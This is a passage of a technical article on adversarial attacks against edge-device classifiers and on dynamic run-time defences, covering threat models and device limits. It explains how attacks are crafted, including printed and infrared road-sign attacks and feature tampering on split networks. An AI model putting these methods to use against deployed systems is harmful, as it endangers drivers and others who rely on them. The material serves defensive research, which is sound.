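# Adversarial attacks on edge-device classifiers and dynamic defences that adjust at run time

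## Edge classifiers, adversarial examples and dynamic defences

An edge classifier is a machine-learning model that labels sensor data on a computer close to the sensor rather than in a distant data centre. Doorbell cameras, drones and vibration monitors on factory pumps can all run one. Local processing shortens the delay and keeps private data off the network. But the hardware has little memory, power or computing time to spare, and it is within reach of people who can control what the sensor picks up.

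An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. Most defences are fixed, meaning that engineers train the most resistant model they can and install it. A dynamic defence changes the model or its processing while the system is in use, for instance by switching between several networks or by running more layers on some images than on others.

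### The devices and where the model runs

The largest edge devices have about a million times as much memory as the smallest. The smallest are microcontrollers, single chips that combine a processor with a little memory and usually run one program. In *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs*, Millar, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a range of microcontrollers with and without a neural processing unit, a circuit built for the multiplications in a neural network. The Raspberry Pi is a full computer on a small board, with an ordinary processor and a Linux-based operating system. NVIDIA's Jetson boards add a graphics processor that can run large networks.

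| Class | Example | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller with accelerator | MAX78000 | 128 KB, plus 512 KB for the accelerator | 11–80 mW |
| Microcontroller without accelerator | ESP32-S3 | about 0.5 MB | 130–157 mW during inference |
| Raspberry Pi | Raspberry Pi 5 | 1–16 GB | 27 W (rating of the power supply, not measured draw) |
| Small Jetson | Orin Nano | 4 or 8 GB | 7–25 W |
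| Large Jetson | AGX Thor | up to 128 GB | 40–130 W |

The AGX Orin falls between the two Jetsons in the table, and NVIDIA sells it with 64 GB and a power setting between 15 and 60 W.

The sensor and the task set the deadline for each frame, whatever the board. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 ms for each one, and a camera that takes 10 leaves 100 ms. In the benchmark by Millar and colleagues, the MAX78000, with its faster processor core in control, finished every network in under 30 ms, which leaves about 3 ms of a 33 ms frame for a defence. The ESP32-S3 needed up to 536 ms, or fewer than two pictures a second. Nearly all the chips ran at 100 MHz so that the designs could be compared fairly, and many can run faster. A Pi or a Jetson has far more computing power, but designers tend to use it for a bigger model, which leaves less time for a defence than the specifications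 suggest.

Models for the smallest chips are tiny. The keyword-spotting network that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body, uses for this class has 38,600 parameters, or about 39 KB at one byte each. Image networks are larger, which is a problem for defences that swap models. One 100-class image network in the benchmark occupies 425 KB of the MAX78000's 512 KB of flash storage, so a second of that size does not fit. Moving data is also slow. When the chip's slower core controlled the process, that network took 44.89 ms per picture to load and unload data and 2.96 ms to do the computation. Another chip, the Himax HX6538 WE2, has 16 MB of flash and moves the data in about 1 ms or less. Millar and colleagues consider it well suited to switching models at run time, but it draws 89 mW when idle, against 11 to 13 mW for the MAX78000.

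A chip's advertised speed is a poor guide to how fast it will run a defence. The Himax chip is rated at 512 billion operations a second and the MAX78000 at 30 billion, yet the MAX78000 ran the network alone about 2.5 times faster. It was slower overall because of its data transfers. Showing that a defence fits a device therefore requires timing the whole path on that device.

Inference can also run on an edge server, a larger machine in the same building or at a mobile base station, which takes images from many cameras and returns labels. A third arrangement splits the network, so that the device runs the first layers and sends the intermediate numbers to the server, which runs the rest. A server has the memory to hold many models, which suits some dynamic defences. With either arrangement, however, the deadline must also cover the network trip, and the link becomes a target. In *Enhancing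 Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview of the EU-funded GuardAI project, Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can jam a drone's communication channels. Jamming would cut the drone off from any defence that runs only on the server.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, define an adversarial example using two classifiers, the model and a human annotator. An altered input is adversarial if the model labels it differently from the original, the human gives both the same label, and the two inputs lie within a set distance of each other in the human's feature space. This definition matches what people mean by the term, but it cannot be computed because nobody has a formula for the human's feature space.

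Experiments therefore put a norm, a measure of the size of a change, in the human's place. Let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ an input that $f$ labels correctly as $y$. Then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make. The most common choice for images is the max norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, which limits how much each pixel value may change but lets all of them change at once. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, limits the combined size of the changes, so a budget of 0.5 allows very different attacks under the two norms. Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A max-norm budget of 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets each value shift by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

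The max norm works well for attacks that edit a digital image, but it is poorly suited to a sticker on a road sign, which changes few pixels by a large amount.

### FGSM and PGD

Both standard attacks use the model's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it.

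Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value increases. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

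Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. If a step leaves the budget, the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside it. For the max norm, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. (The original paper prints the gradient at $x$, but the attack evaluates it at the current point $x^t$.) Attackers usually run the attack several times, each from a random point inside the budget, because the loss surface has many local maxima.

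To see how much gradient attacks miss by stopping at one of those peaks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture remains unproven, and they allow that isolated, much higher peaks could exist where gradient methods rarely land.

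### A worked example

A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. It computes a score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ and picks one of two classes by the sign. The gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$, whatever the input. To lower the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and adds $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative, so that every pixel value pushes the same way:

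$$\Delta s = -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -\varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the mean absolute weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the input to three of the five networks in the microcontroller benchmark, has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values. With $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, though no pixel value has changed by more than about 3%. (Values already at black or white cannot move further, so the real shift is a little smaller.)

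If the model is a logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, a shift of 0.96 is enough to flip every correctly classified image whose correct class had a probability below about 72%. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each input value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. A classifier can therefore be very steady under noise and still be fooled by an attack, so a robustness test that uses only random noise does not show whether the classifier can resist attacks.

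The shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A 96 by 96 colour image has nine times as many values as a 32 by 32 one, so at the same mean weight the same budget would move the score by 8.7. Models trained on larger images may well have smaller weights, so the increase may be less than ninefold, but a high-resolution sensor still gives no protection by itself.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for this kind of model, meaning that no other change within the max-norm budget increases the loss more. The attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. This budget is large, although people can still read the digits, which are nearly pure black and white.

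Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training go smoothly. A deeper network on the full set of ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM examples at the same budget. The success of such a crude attack is decent evidence for their view. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

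### What the attacker knows, and how to read the scores

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradients above directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. Some black-box attacks use repeated queries to estimate a useful direction in which to change the input. Others, such as transfer attacks, don't need this estimate. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses full access to it to craft adversarial examples, and presents them to the target. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to make related mistakes.

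Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model labels correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), which set up a standard benchmark for robust accuracy, defines it in the usual way as the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under *every* allowed perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation of an image in practice, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that this share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower it, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

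A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. The best colour-image model that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. The budget matters as much. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), an unhardened model classified none of 10,000 test inputs correctly at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ or 0.2. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, those budgets are roughly three and six times 8/255.

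Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that produce a wrong label. If the attacker perturbs only inputs the model classified correctly, a model with 90% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The calculation is different for papers that attack all inputs, including those the model already misclassified.

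Gradient masking can make all of these numbers unreliable. It occurs when a model looks robust because the attack cannot find useful gradients, although adversarial examples still exist and another method would find them.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

The best-known way to make a fixed model more robust is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This has three drawbacks on edge devices. It usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs, and microcontrollers lack that capacity. Finally, Savva and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that much of the benefit is lost when engineers convert the weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, the format that every network in the microcontroller benchmark used.

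Dynamic defences may help, but researchers use "dynamic" to mean three different things. Some defences change at random, some react to the input, and some react to conditions such as the share of inputs that are attacks, the deadline or the available power. The three kinds fail in different ways, and only the random kind depends on keeping something secret from the attacker.

Defences that change a system at random are often called moving target defences. They might pick one of several networks for each image or reshuffle the system's settings every minute. The attacker may know the whole design and every network in the pool, but not which one is active, so the random choice acts like a cryptographic key. The defence helps only to the extent that adversarial examples fail to transfer between networks in the pool. If one perturbation fools every network, random selection gives no protection.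 NIST describes "universal" perturbations that work on most images and transfer between network designs.

How often the system switches networks also matters. Suppose a perturbation fools one in five of the networks it can draw from. If the system draws a new network for each frame, an attacker who holds the same object in front of the camera for ten frames has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong label. If it draws once and keeps that network, the chance is 20%, but then all ten labels are wrong. Which is worse depends on whether a single wrong label does any harm. Keeping one network for long also gives an attacker time to query it. According to NIST, recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and a device that answers 30 times a second gives that many answers in about half a minute. If the attacker can read those answers, a network kept for longer than this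 is practically a fixed model.

Randomness also makes a defence hard to judge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists randomised defences among the causes of gradient masking, because the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Savva and colleagues used this kind of attack on their purifier, which adds random noise to each image and then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and the adversarial perturbation. The standard version needs hundreds of steps per image. Theirs is over 85% smaller and up to 60 times faster, including on a Jetson Xavier NX, and its robust accuracy under the averaging attack was 74.3%, against 55.7% for the standard version. The extra speed is useful on edge devices, but the robustness figure is odd. A compressed copy would not be expected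 to beat the original by nearly 19 points, so gradient masking is the first explanation to rule out.

A defence that reacts to the input can vary how much processing each image gets. An easy image leaves the network after a few layers, while a suspicious one goes through more layers or to a second model. This saves computation on a small device because the more demanding protection runs only when an image triggers it. However, the route depends only on the rule and the input, and the attacker chooses the input. An attacker who knows the rule can search for a perturbation that both fools the model and takes the weakest route. Attackers can also target the device's computing budget. NIST describes energy-latency attacks, which aim to disrupt a system's service and need only query access. If the defence works only while the attacker doesn't know the rule, the protection comes from hiding the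 design rather than from adapting to the input.

GuardAI's object detector for drones has a simple rule of this type. It compares boxes from a colour camera and an infrared camera, and where they overlap by more than half, it uses the infrared one. Under noise, the detection score (mean average precision) was 20.89% with both cameras and 16.23% with colour alone. On clean images, the second camera raised the score far more, from 39.87% to 53.31%, so the gain under noise looks like the ordinary benefit of a second sensor. The attack tested was also only Gaussian noise, which the linear example shows is a weak substitute for an adversarial attack.

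A system that reacts to conditions looks beyond the single image. One such condition is the attack share $\alpha$, the fraction of incoming requests that are adversarial. Over all traffic, a model's accuracy is

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + \alpha\cdot\text{robust accuracy}.$$

A hypothetical model with 94% clean and 10% robust accuracy is more accurate overall than one with 84% and 50% when fewer than a fifth of requests are attacks, and less accurate when more are. A fixed installation has to use one model chosen in advance, while a system that can estimate $\alpha$, the fraction of requests that are attacks, can switch between them. Power limits and deadlines are also reasons to switch models. Software can switch NVIDIA's older Jetson AGX Xavier modules between 10, 15 and 30 W power profiles at run time, and a network that meets its deadline at 30 W may miss it at 10 W.

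None of this needs a secret either, but it does need a good estimate of the condition, and an attacker can interfere with that estimate. With the two invented models, an attacker can keep the attack share just under a fifth and face the weak model indefinitely, or send a flood of crude attacks and lower accuracy by ten points for every honest user. GuardAI describes a planned recommender that would be trained on simulated attacks and then choose among defences according to the current threat, the latency limit and the energy budget. The design has no test results yet, and a good first test would be to have an attacker deliberately feed it false information about the threat.

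## Deciding which attackers the device must withstand

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a defence has to stop. It covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, physical access and time. For a camera that reads road signs, it might describe an attacker who has owned the same type of car for six months and has copies of all its networks. The attacker wants the victim's car to detect a stop sign where there is none, and may place one printed sheet beside the road but cannot touch the car. The attacker does not know which network the car will be using as it drives past. This description is specific enough for an engineer to test a defence against, unlike a claim that a device is "robust to adversarial attacks".

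Attackers mainly learn about a model by training a substitute, querying a device that runs it, or copying the model out of a device. They then need to deliver the attack, for example by placing a printed image in the scene or altering data on a network link. Many real attacks combine a method of learning with a method of delivery, so blocking one route does not necessarily stop the attack.

### Training a substitute model

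This attacker needs to know the task and have some similar data. For road signs, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark provides a large public set of photographs from real roads. The attacker trains the substitute on these photographs and relies on adversarial examples that fool the substitute to fool the device too.

Keeping the weights, architecture and training data secret lowers the attack's success rate but does not prevent the attack, which needs none of them. How much the rate falls depends on how the attacker makes the examples. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, argue that attacks which adjust individual pixels overfit to the substitute and so transfer poorly. Their own attack, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to produce images that look like logos or graffiti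 to people but that sign-recognition systems classify as a particular sign. In physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels, DiffSign succeeded 83.3% of the time on average, about 3.6 and 4.9 times the rates of two earlier attacks. It also transferred well across seven recognition models.

Suppose a defender trains five networks to switch between, all with the same architecture and data but different random starting points. The attacker's substitute model is much like a sixth. If adversarial examples made with it fool one of the five, they will probably fool most of the others too, and switching will achieve little.

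### Querying a device the attacker owns

An attacker who buys the product can give it inputs and record its outputs. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can see the classifier's output probabilities, for instance through a car's debug interface. They add that an owner could hold up a manipulated sign and see what appears on the dashboard.

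An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell whether each small change helped, while one who sees only a dashboard gets at most the final label. Using the dashboard is also slower. At one trial a minute, NIST's figure of 1,000 queries would take about 17 hours, compared with about half a minute at 30 answers a second. Closing the interface and hiding the probabilities don't reduce clean accuracy, so it makes sense to do both before adding a more complicated defence. Neither will stop attackers permanently, since query attacks keep getting more efficient. The one that Zimmer and colleagues built needs up to 65% fewer queries than earlier methods.

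A device can disrupt a query-based attack by changing its model before the attacker has collected enough outputs. Switching models at random during the queries makes the outputs noisy, but the attacker can repeat each query and average the results. Giving every unit a different model would help more, because the attacker would learn only about their own unit, although adversarial examples made for that unit might still transfer to others.

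### Copying the model from memory or a software release

Sometimes the attacker can copy the model. If the manufacturer publishes updates as downloadable files or supplies the classifier inside a phone app, the package may contain the network in a standard format. An attacker with physical access to the device can read the stored weights through an open debugging port or directly from an unprotected external memory chip. Many microcontrollers can lock their memory against reading, and some products encrypt the stored network, but the chip still has to decrypt the weights to use them. If one attacker copies the model and shares it, others can use it too.

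The attacker then has white-box access and needs no further queries. This is a particular problem for defences that store a pool of networks, because someone who copies the flash storage gets the whole pool. The choice of network can stay secret only if the attacker cannot predict the random numbers used to make it. A generator that starts from the same seed in every unit, or from the time since power-up, is a poor source of these numbers.

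Weights that a device creates after it leaves the factory would not appear in a leaked software release. They would also protect the device if the attacker dismantled another unit, as long as adversarial examples did not transfer between the two, but not if the attacker could read the device's memory while it was running.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and shared models

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the key. This is practical because the design is in every unit sold, is known to everyone who worked on it, and takes a long time to replace, while a key can be changed in a moment.

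A dynamic defence should withstand an attacker who has every network, the rule for switching between them and the thresholds of any detector, and who lacks only the current random draw.

Comparing a dynamic defence to encryption overstates the defence's strength. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, but an attacker facing a device with five stored networks has only five to guess from. A wrong guess at a key also yields nothing, whereas an adversarial example made for the wrong network often still works. If one perturbation fools 900 of a system's 1,000 configurations, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time without guessing which one is active. The number of configurations therefore means little without measuring how often adversarial examples transfer between them.

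Attackers also have time, because manufacturers usually install the same model in thousands of units and leave it there until the next update. An attacker can study one unit at home, with as much computing power as they can afford, and use the result on all the others. If updates come every 13 weeks and an attack takes two weeks to develop, it can work for the remaining 11. Switching among five networks every second doesn't shorten that period if the networks themselves stay the same. Installing new weights might shorten it, and so might giving each unit different weights.

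### Printed signs and infrared light

A physical attacker needs a printer or a lamp and a place within the camera's view. A physical threat model should specify the size and position of the adversarial object, the distances, angles and lighting under which it must work, and whether a passer-by would notice it. These details should take the place of a perturbation budget.

The object also has to keep working as the camera moves. Attackers usually handle this with a method known as expectation over transformation:

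$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\big].$$

Here $t$ is a random change of distance, angle or brightness drawn from a set $T$. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the average loss over these changes. The attack may weaken defences that randomly crop or resize each image, since $\delta$ is already chosen to work under similar variation.

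*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's recognition system in real driving, without access to the model's internals. Much of the later work has used research models and smaller props. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which places adversarial patches along the edges of signs, tested its attack with signs printed on A4 paper. All four models classified the unaltered prints correctly, so the patches caused the errors. But an A4 sheet is only 21 cm wide, and a 60 cm road sign looks the same size from nearly three times as far away, where haze and poor focus matter more. The patches worked at much the same distances and angles on all four models, so a car that switched among them would remain vulnerable from those positions.

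A large test suggested that attacks that succeed in the laboratory often fail on commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on four commercial cars. Only two of the 30 combinations of attack and target (6.67%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Those two worked reliably, so commercial systems are not immune.

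Part of the explanation seems to be that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, a sticker has to work during the whole approach. Suppose the sticker hides the sign in 95% of frames, and the sign is in view for two seconds at 30 frames a second. If the frames were independent, the sticker would hide the sign in all 60 frames only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Under the same assumption, a fake sign that passes for a stop sign in only 5% of frames would succeed at least once in about 95% of approaches. In practice, neighbouring frames are similar and a system may require several detections before it accepts a sign, so the true gap is smaller, but hiding a real sign should still be harder than faking one.

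The attacker's goal also affects how a dynamic defence should switch. If the car draws a new network for each frame and stores a sign as soon as one network detects it, it gets many chances to recognise a sign that a sticker is meant to hide. A fake sign gets just as many chances to fool a network, and the car stores that false detection too. The same switching rule may therefore help against hidden signs but make fake ones more effective, which is a good reason to name the attacker's goal in the threat model.

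The later results from Ma and colleagues fit this account. Their attack, DiffSign, creates fake signs. It succeeded 97% of the time against the recognition systems of two leading car brands, with two types of sign in different positions. In a simulation of the whole vehicle, it caused unnecessary emergency stops in every run, while the earlier attacks caused none. The 97% and the 6.67% are not directly comparable, because the cars, attacks and goals differ. The two studies also share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Even so, the newer result shows that academic attacks can work on commercial systems, so we cannot conclude from the older result that those systems are safe.

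Attackers can also use infrared light instead of printed images. Zimmer and colleagues print a pattern on transparent film and shine an infrared flashlight through it onto a sign, where the pattern is invisible to people but detectable by many cameras. The equipment costs less than $50, fits in a box about 20 cm long and takes tens of seconds to set up. The attack can make a classifier output a chosen wrong label, and success rates reached 100% in some conditions, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. It requires a camera without an infrared filter, which manufacturers often leave out because it adds cost and makes cameras worse in low light. Zimmer and colleagues also built a detector for the attack, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of up to 99%. For a camera used only in daylight, a filter looks simpler than any change to the model.

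A printed sheet or a strip of film stays the same once it is in place. This gives random switching an advantage, because the car can pick a network at random after the attacker has chosen the pattern. The advantage disappears if the pattern fools most of the networks.

### Tampering with a split network

When a neural network is split between a device and a server, an attacker on the link between them can replace the intermediate values, or features, sent across it. *AdVAR-DNN* (Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy, 2025) presents such an attack, which requires no knowledge of the network or the layer where it is split.

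The attacker first records features as they pass and uses them to train a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses its input into a short code, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. To attack, the program encodes the victim's features as $z_o$, mixes in the code of a different sample, $z_t$, and decodes the result:

$$z_\nu = (1-\nu)\,z_o + \nu\, z_t .$$

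The strength $\nu$ runs from 0, where the original features are only encoded and rebuilt, to 1, where they are replaced entirely. Yousefi and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The results below are for some of the split points they tried.

| Network and split | Normal accuracy | Rebuilt only (ν = 0) | Full attack (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 12 | 82.2% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
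| VGG19, layer 16 | 82.2% | 50.1% | 42.5% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 78.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet, layer 50 | 69.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look, because in most rows the autoencoder rebuilds the features so badly that much of the accuracy is lost before it makes any malicious change. Random data on the link would also cause wrong labels. The convincing case is the layer 20 split of VGG19, where rebuilding lowers accuracy by only about four points. The full attack there makes every label wrong with an average confidence of about 99%, so a server that checks for uncertain answers would not flag the wrong labels. About 2,000 recorded samples were enough for most of the effect. A camera sending 30 frames a second transmits that many in just over a minute,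 although consecutive frames vary much less than the photographs in the experiment.

This attack has no perturbation budget, because nobody looks at the features. Training the classifier to resist small pixel changes does not protect it against features that belong to a different image.

An attacker who can only eavesdrop on the link is also a threat. *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025) shows that leaked features can help an attacker craft adversarial inputs that transfer to the split model. The attacker can use these features to build a better substitute model, then deliver the attack through the camera.

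Moving the split point would interfere with the autoencoder attack, since the attacker needs a separate autoencoder for each network and layer. But an attacker can tell from the features where the split is. Yousefi and colleagues clustered the features with a standard method and could separate the two networks, and two layers of the same network, with scores between 0.76 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect separation. An attacker willing to train an autoencoder for each split could then load the right one.

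A message authentication code looks like a better answer to tampering on the link. The device uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each message, and the server rejects any message whose tag doesn't match. Yousefi and colleagues assume an unprotected link because security takes up a lot of a small device's resources. Their follow-up paper gives homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation as examples of such security, but those methods let machines compute on data they cannot read, which is much harder than detecting an alteration. Tags don't stop an eavesdropper from reading unencrypted features, or a compromised device from putting a valid tag on false ones.

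### Detecting altered features

In the follow-up, *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) try to detect the autoencoder attack on links with electrical interference. A simple detector can train its own autoencoder on normal features, then flag any features that the autoencoder rebuilds badly or gives an unusual code. Such a detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of normal samples on a clean link but 30.1% on a noisy one, or about nine false alarms a second for a camera at 30 frames a second. Interference of this type hardly affected the classifier itself; even noise that Yousefi and Debroy label "severe" lowered VGG19's accuracy by only 0.57 points.

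Their improvement relies on interference coming in bursts and corrupting only a few of the numbers. For each sample, the detector compares the features with their rebuilt versions and calculates the median absolute deviation of the differences, a measure of spread that a few huge values barely affect. A second model, trained only on normal traffic, combines this value with the other measurements and flags outliers.

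Yousefi and Debroy report the results as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks an attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For VGG19 split at layer 20, the new detector scored 0.82 to 0.86 under moderate noise, depending on the strength of the attack, while a version without the noise measurements scored 0.35 to 0.73. Under severe noise, the new detector's score fell to 0.56 at $\nu = 0.8$, within the range they consider most dangerous, although it still classified about 73% of samples correctly when both classes counted equally. When VGG19 was split at earlier layers, the detector was nearly perfect under the same noise.

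Those earlier splits can be slow to check. On a server with a graphics processor, the detector took 13 ms per sample at layer 20 and 47 ms at layer 12, longer than the 33 ms frame. More fundamentally, the attacker in these tests could neither see nor query the detector. An attacker who knew the design could train the malicious autoencoder to keep the detector's measurements low, so the scores apply only to an uninformed attacker.

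*SHEATH*, by Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, deals with a different attacker. Its network runs across several small devices, such as a group of drones, with one layer on each. The links are secure, but some of the devices may be compromised. A trusted device placed after a suspect one repeats a small part of the suspect device's work. If the suspect layer has 64 filters, each producing one grid of features, the trusted device might recompute five grids and compare them with those it received. If it finds any difference, it assumes tampering, discards the suspect output and uses a small extra network to estimate the 59 missing grids.

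SHEATH classified 89.8% to 98.6% of cases correctly in three small networks with one recomputed filter, and nearly 100% with five. The tests with one filter produced no false alarms. Strong random noise lowered one network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.9% to 18.4%, and SHEATH restored it to 97.6%. The recovered accuracy was the same at every noise level, as expected, because SHEATH discards the corrupted output.

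All of this ran in simulation on one PC. Real devices with different chips may round numbers slightly differently, so a rule that treats any difference as an attack could raise constant false alarms. Two compromised devices in a row can also defeat the check, because the trusted device no longer receives clean input to recompute from.

How long SHEATH takes depends on how often attacks happen. In the timing test, detection took 0.203 seconds and recovery another 0.463, while repeating the suspect layer in full took 0.278. SHEATH is therefore faster on average only if fewer than about 16% of inputs trigger recovery. A persistent attacker can trigger it on every input, in which case repeating the layer in full is both faster and simpler.

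The defence has another weakness if, following Kerckhoffs's principle, we assume the attacker knows which five filters the trusted device recomputes. The compromised device can then leave those five alone and alter the other 59. Choosing five at random for each input would prevent this, and the choice would be a real key. An attacker who altered half of the 64 grids would then escape detection less than 3% of the time, and one who altered ten would escape about 41% of the time. The trusted device would still compute only five filters, but it would have to store all 64, and the recovery network would probably need retraining to work from any five.

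### Attacker levels

The table below ranks attackers by what they know, and an attacker at any level may also have physical access to the scene. A designer should measure robust accuracy at each level that applies, since a defence that looks strong against an outsider may fail once someone has copied the software. For a product on public sale, the designer should base any security claim on the last row.

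| Attacker level | What the attacker has | What can stay secret | Change that could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the task | Public data and substitute models | Weights, design, training data | A model on which the substitutes' examples fail |
| Owns a unit | Labels or probabilities for chosen inputs | Weights, and the models in other units | New weights before the queries suffice, or different weights in each unit |
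| Has access to the link | Features passing between devices | Weights and authentication keys | Moving the split point, which only delays the attack; authentication tags stop alterations in transit |
| Has copied one model | Full white-box access to that model | Any model not in the copied release | A switch to models with low transfer from the copied one |
| Knows everything except the current random draw | Every model, the switching rule and any detector's thresholds | The draw itself | A fresh, unpredictable draw among models that no single perturbation fools |

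## Measuring and hardening the fixed model first

A dynamic defence uses memory and time that a fixed model could use instead. A device with room for five small networks also has room for one network five times as large, and a device that can run three networks on every image could run one much deeper network in the same time. A dynamic defence should therefore be compared with the static baseline, the best fixed model that fits the same memory and meets the same deadline. For example, a switching scheme that raises an unprotected network's robust accuracy from 5% to 35% is still the weaker defence if a single network trained on adversarial examples reaches 45% on the same board.

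### Quantisation and pruning

Networks usually learn with 32-bit floating-point numbers, while small chips run them with 8-bit integers. Quantisation is the conversion from one to the other. It replaces each real number $r$ with an integer $q$, using a scale $S$ and a zero point $Z$:

$$r \approx S\,(q - Z).$$

An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so if the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, one step is about 0.008 and rounding moves each weight by up to half a step. The network shrinks to a quarter of its size. The chip also rounds the input and the values that pass between layers, so two inputs that round to the same integers produce identical outputs. Rounding the input does not defend against an attack that can change each pixel by up to 8/255, which is eight steps of an 8-bit image.

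Pruning deletes the weights that matter least, usually the smallest, and then retrains the rest. Deleting scattered weights speeds up the network only if the chip or its software can skip zeros. Deleting whole filters leaves a smaller ordinary network, which runs faster on any chip.

Pruning probably does little to protect a network, judging by the linear classifier from the first section. An attacker can shift that classifier's score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the weights follow a bell curve, the smallest half contribute about a fifth of the sum, so deleting them still leaves the attacker with about 80% of that shift. Pruning may also remove capacity that a robust network was using, so engineers need to measure robust accuracy again afterwards.

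### Evidence on 8-bit networks

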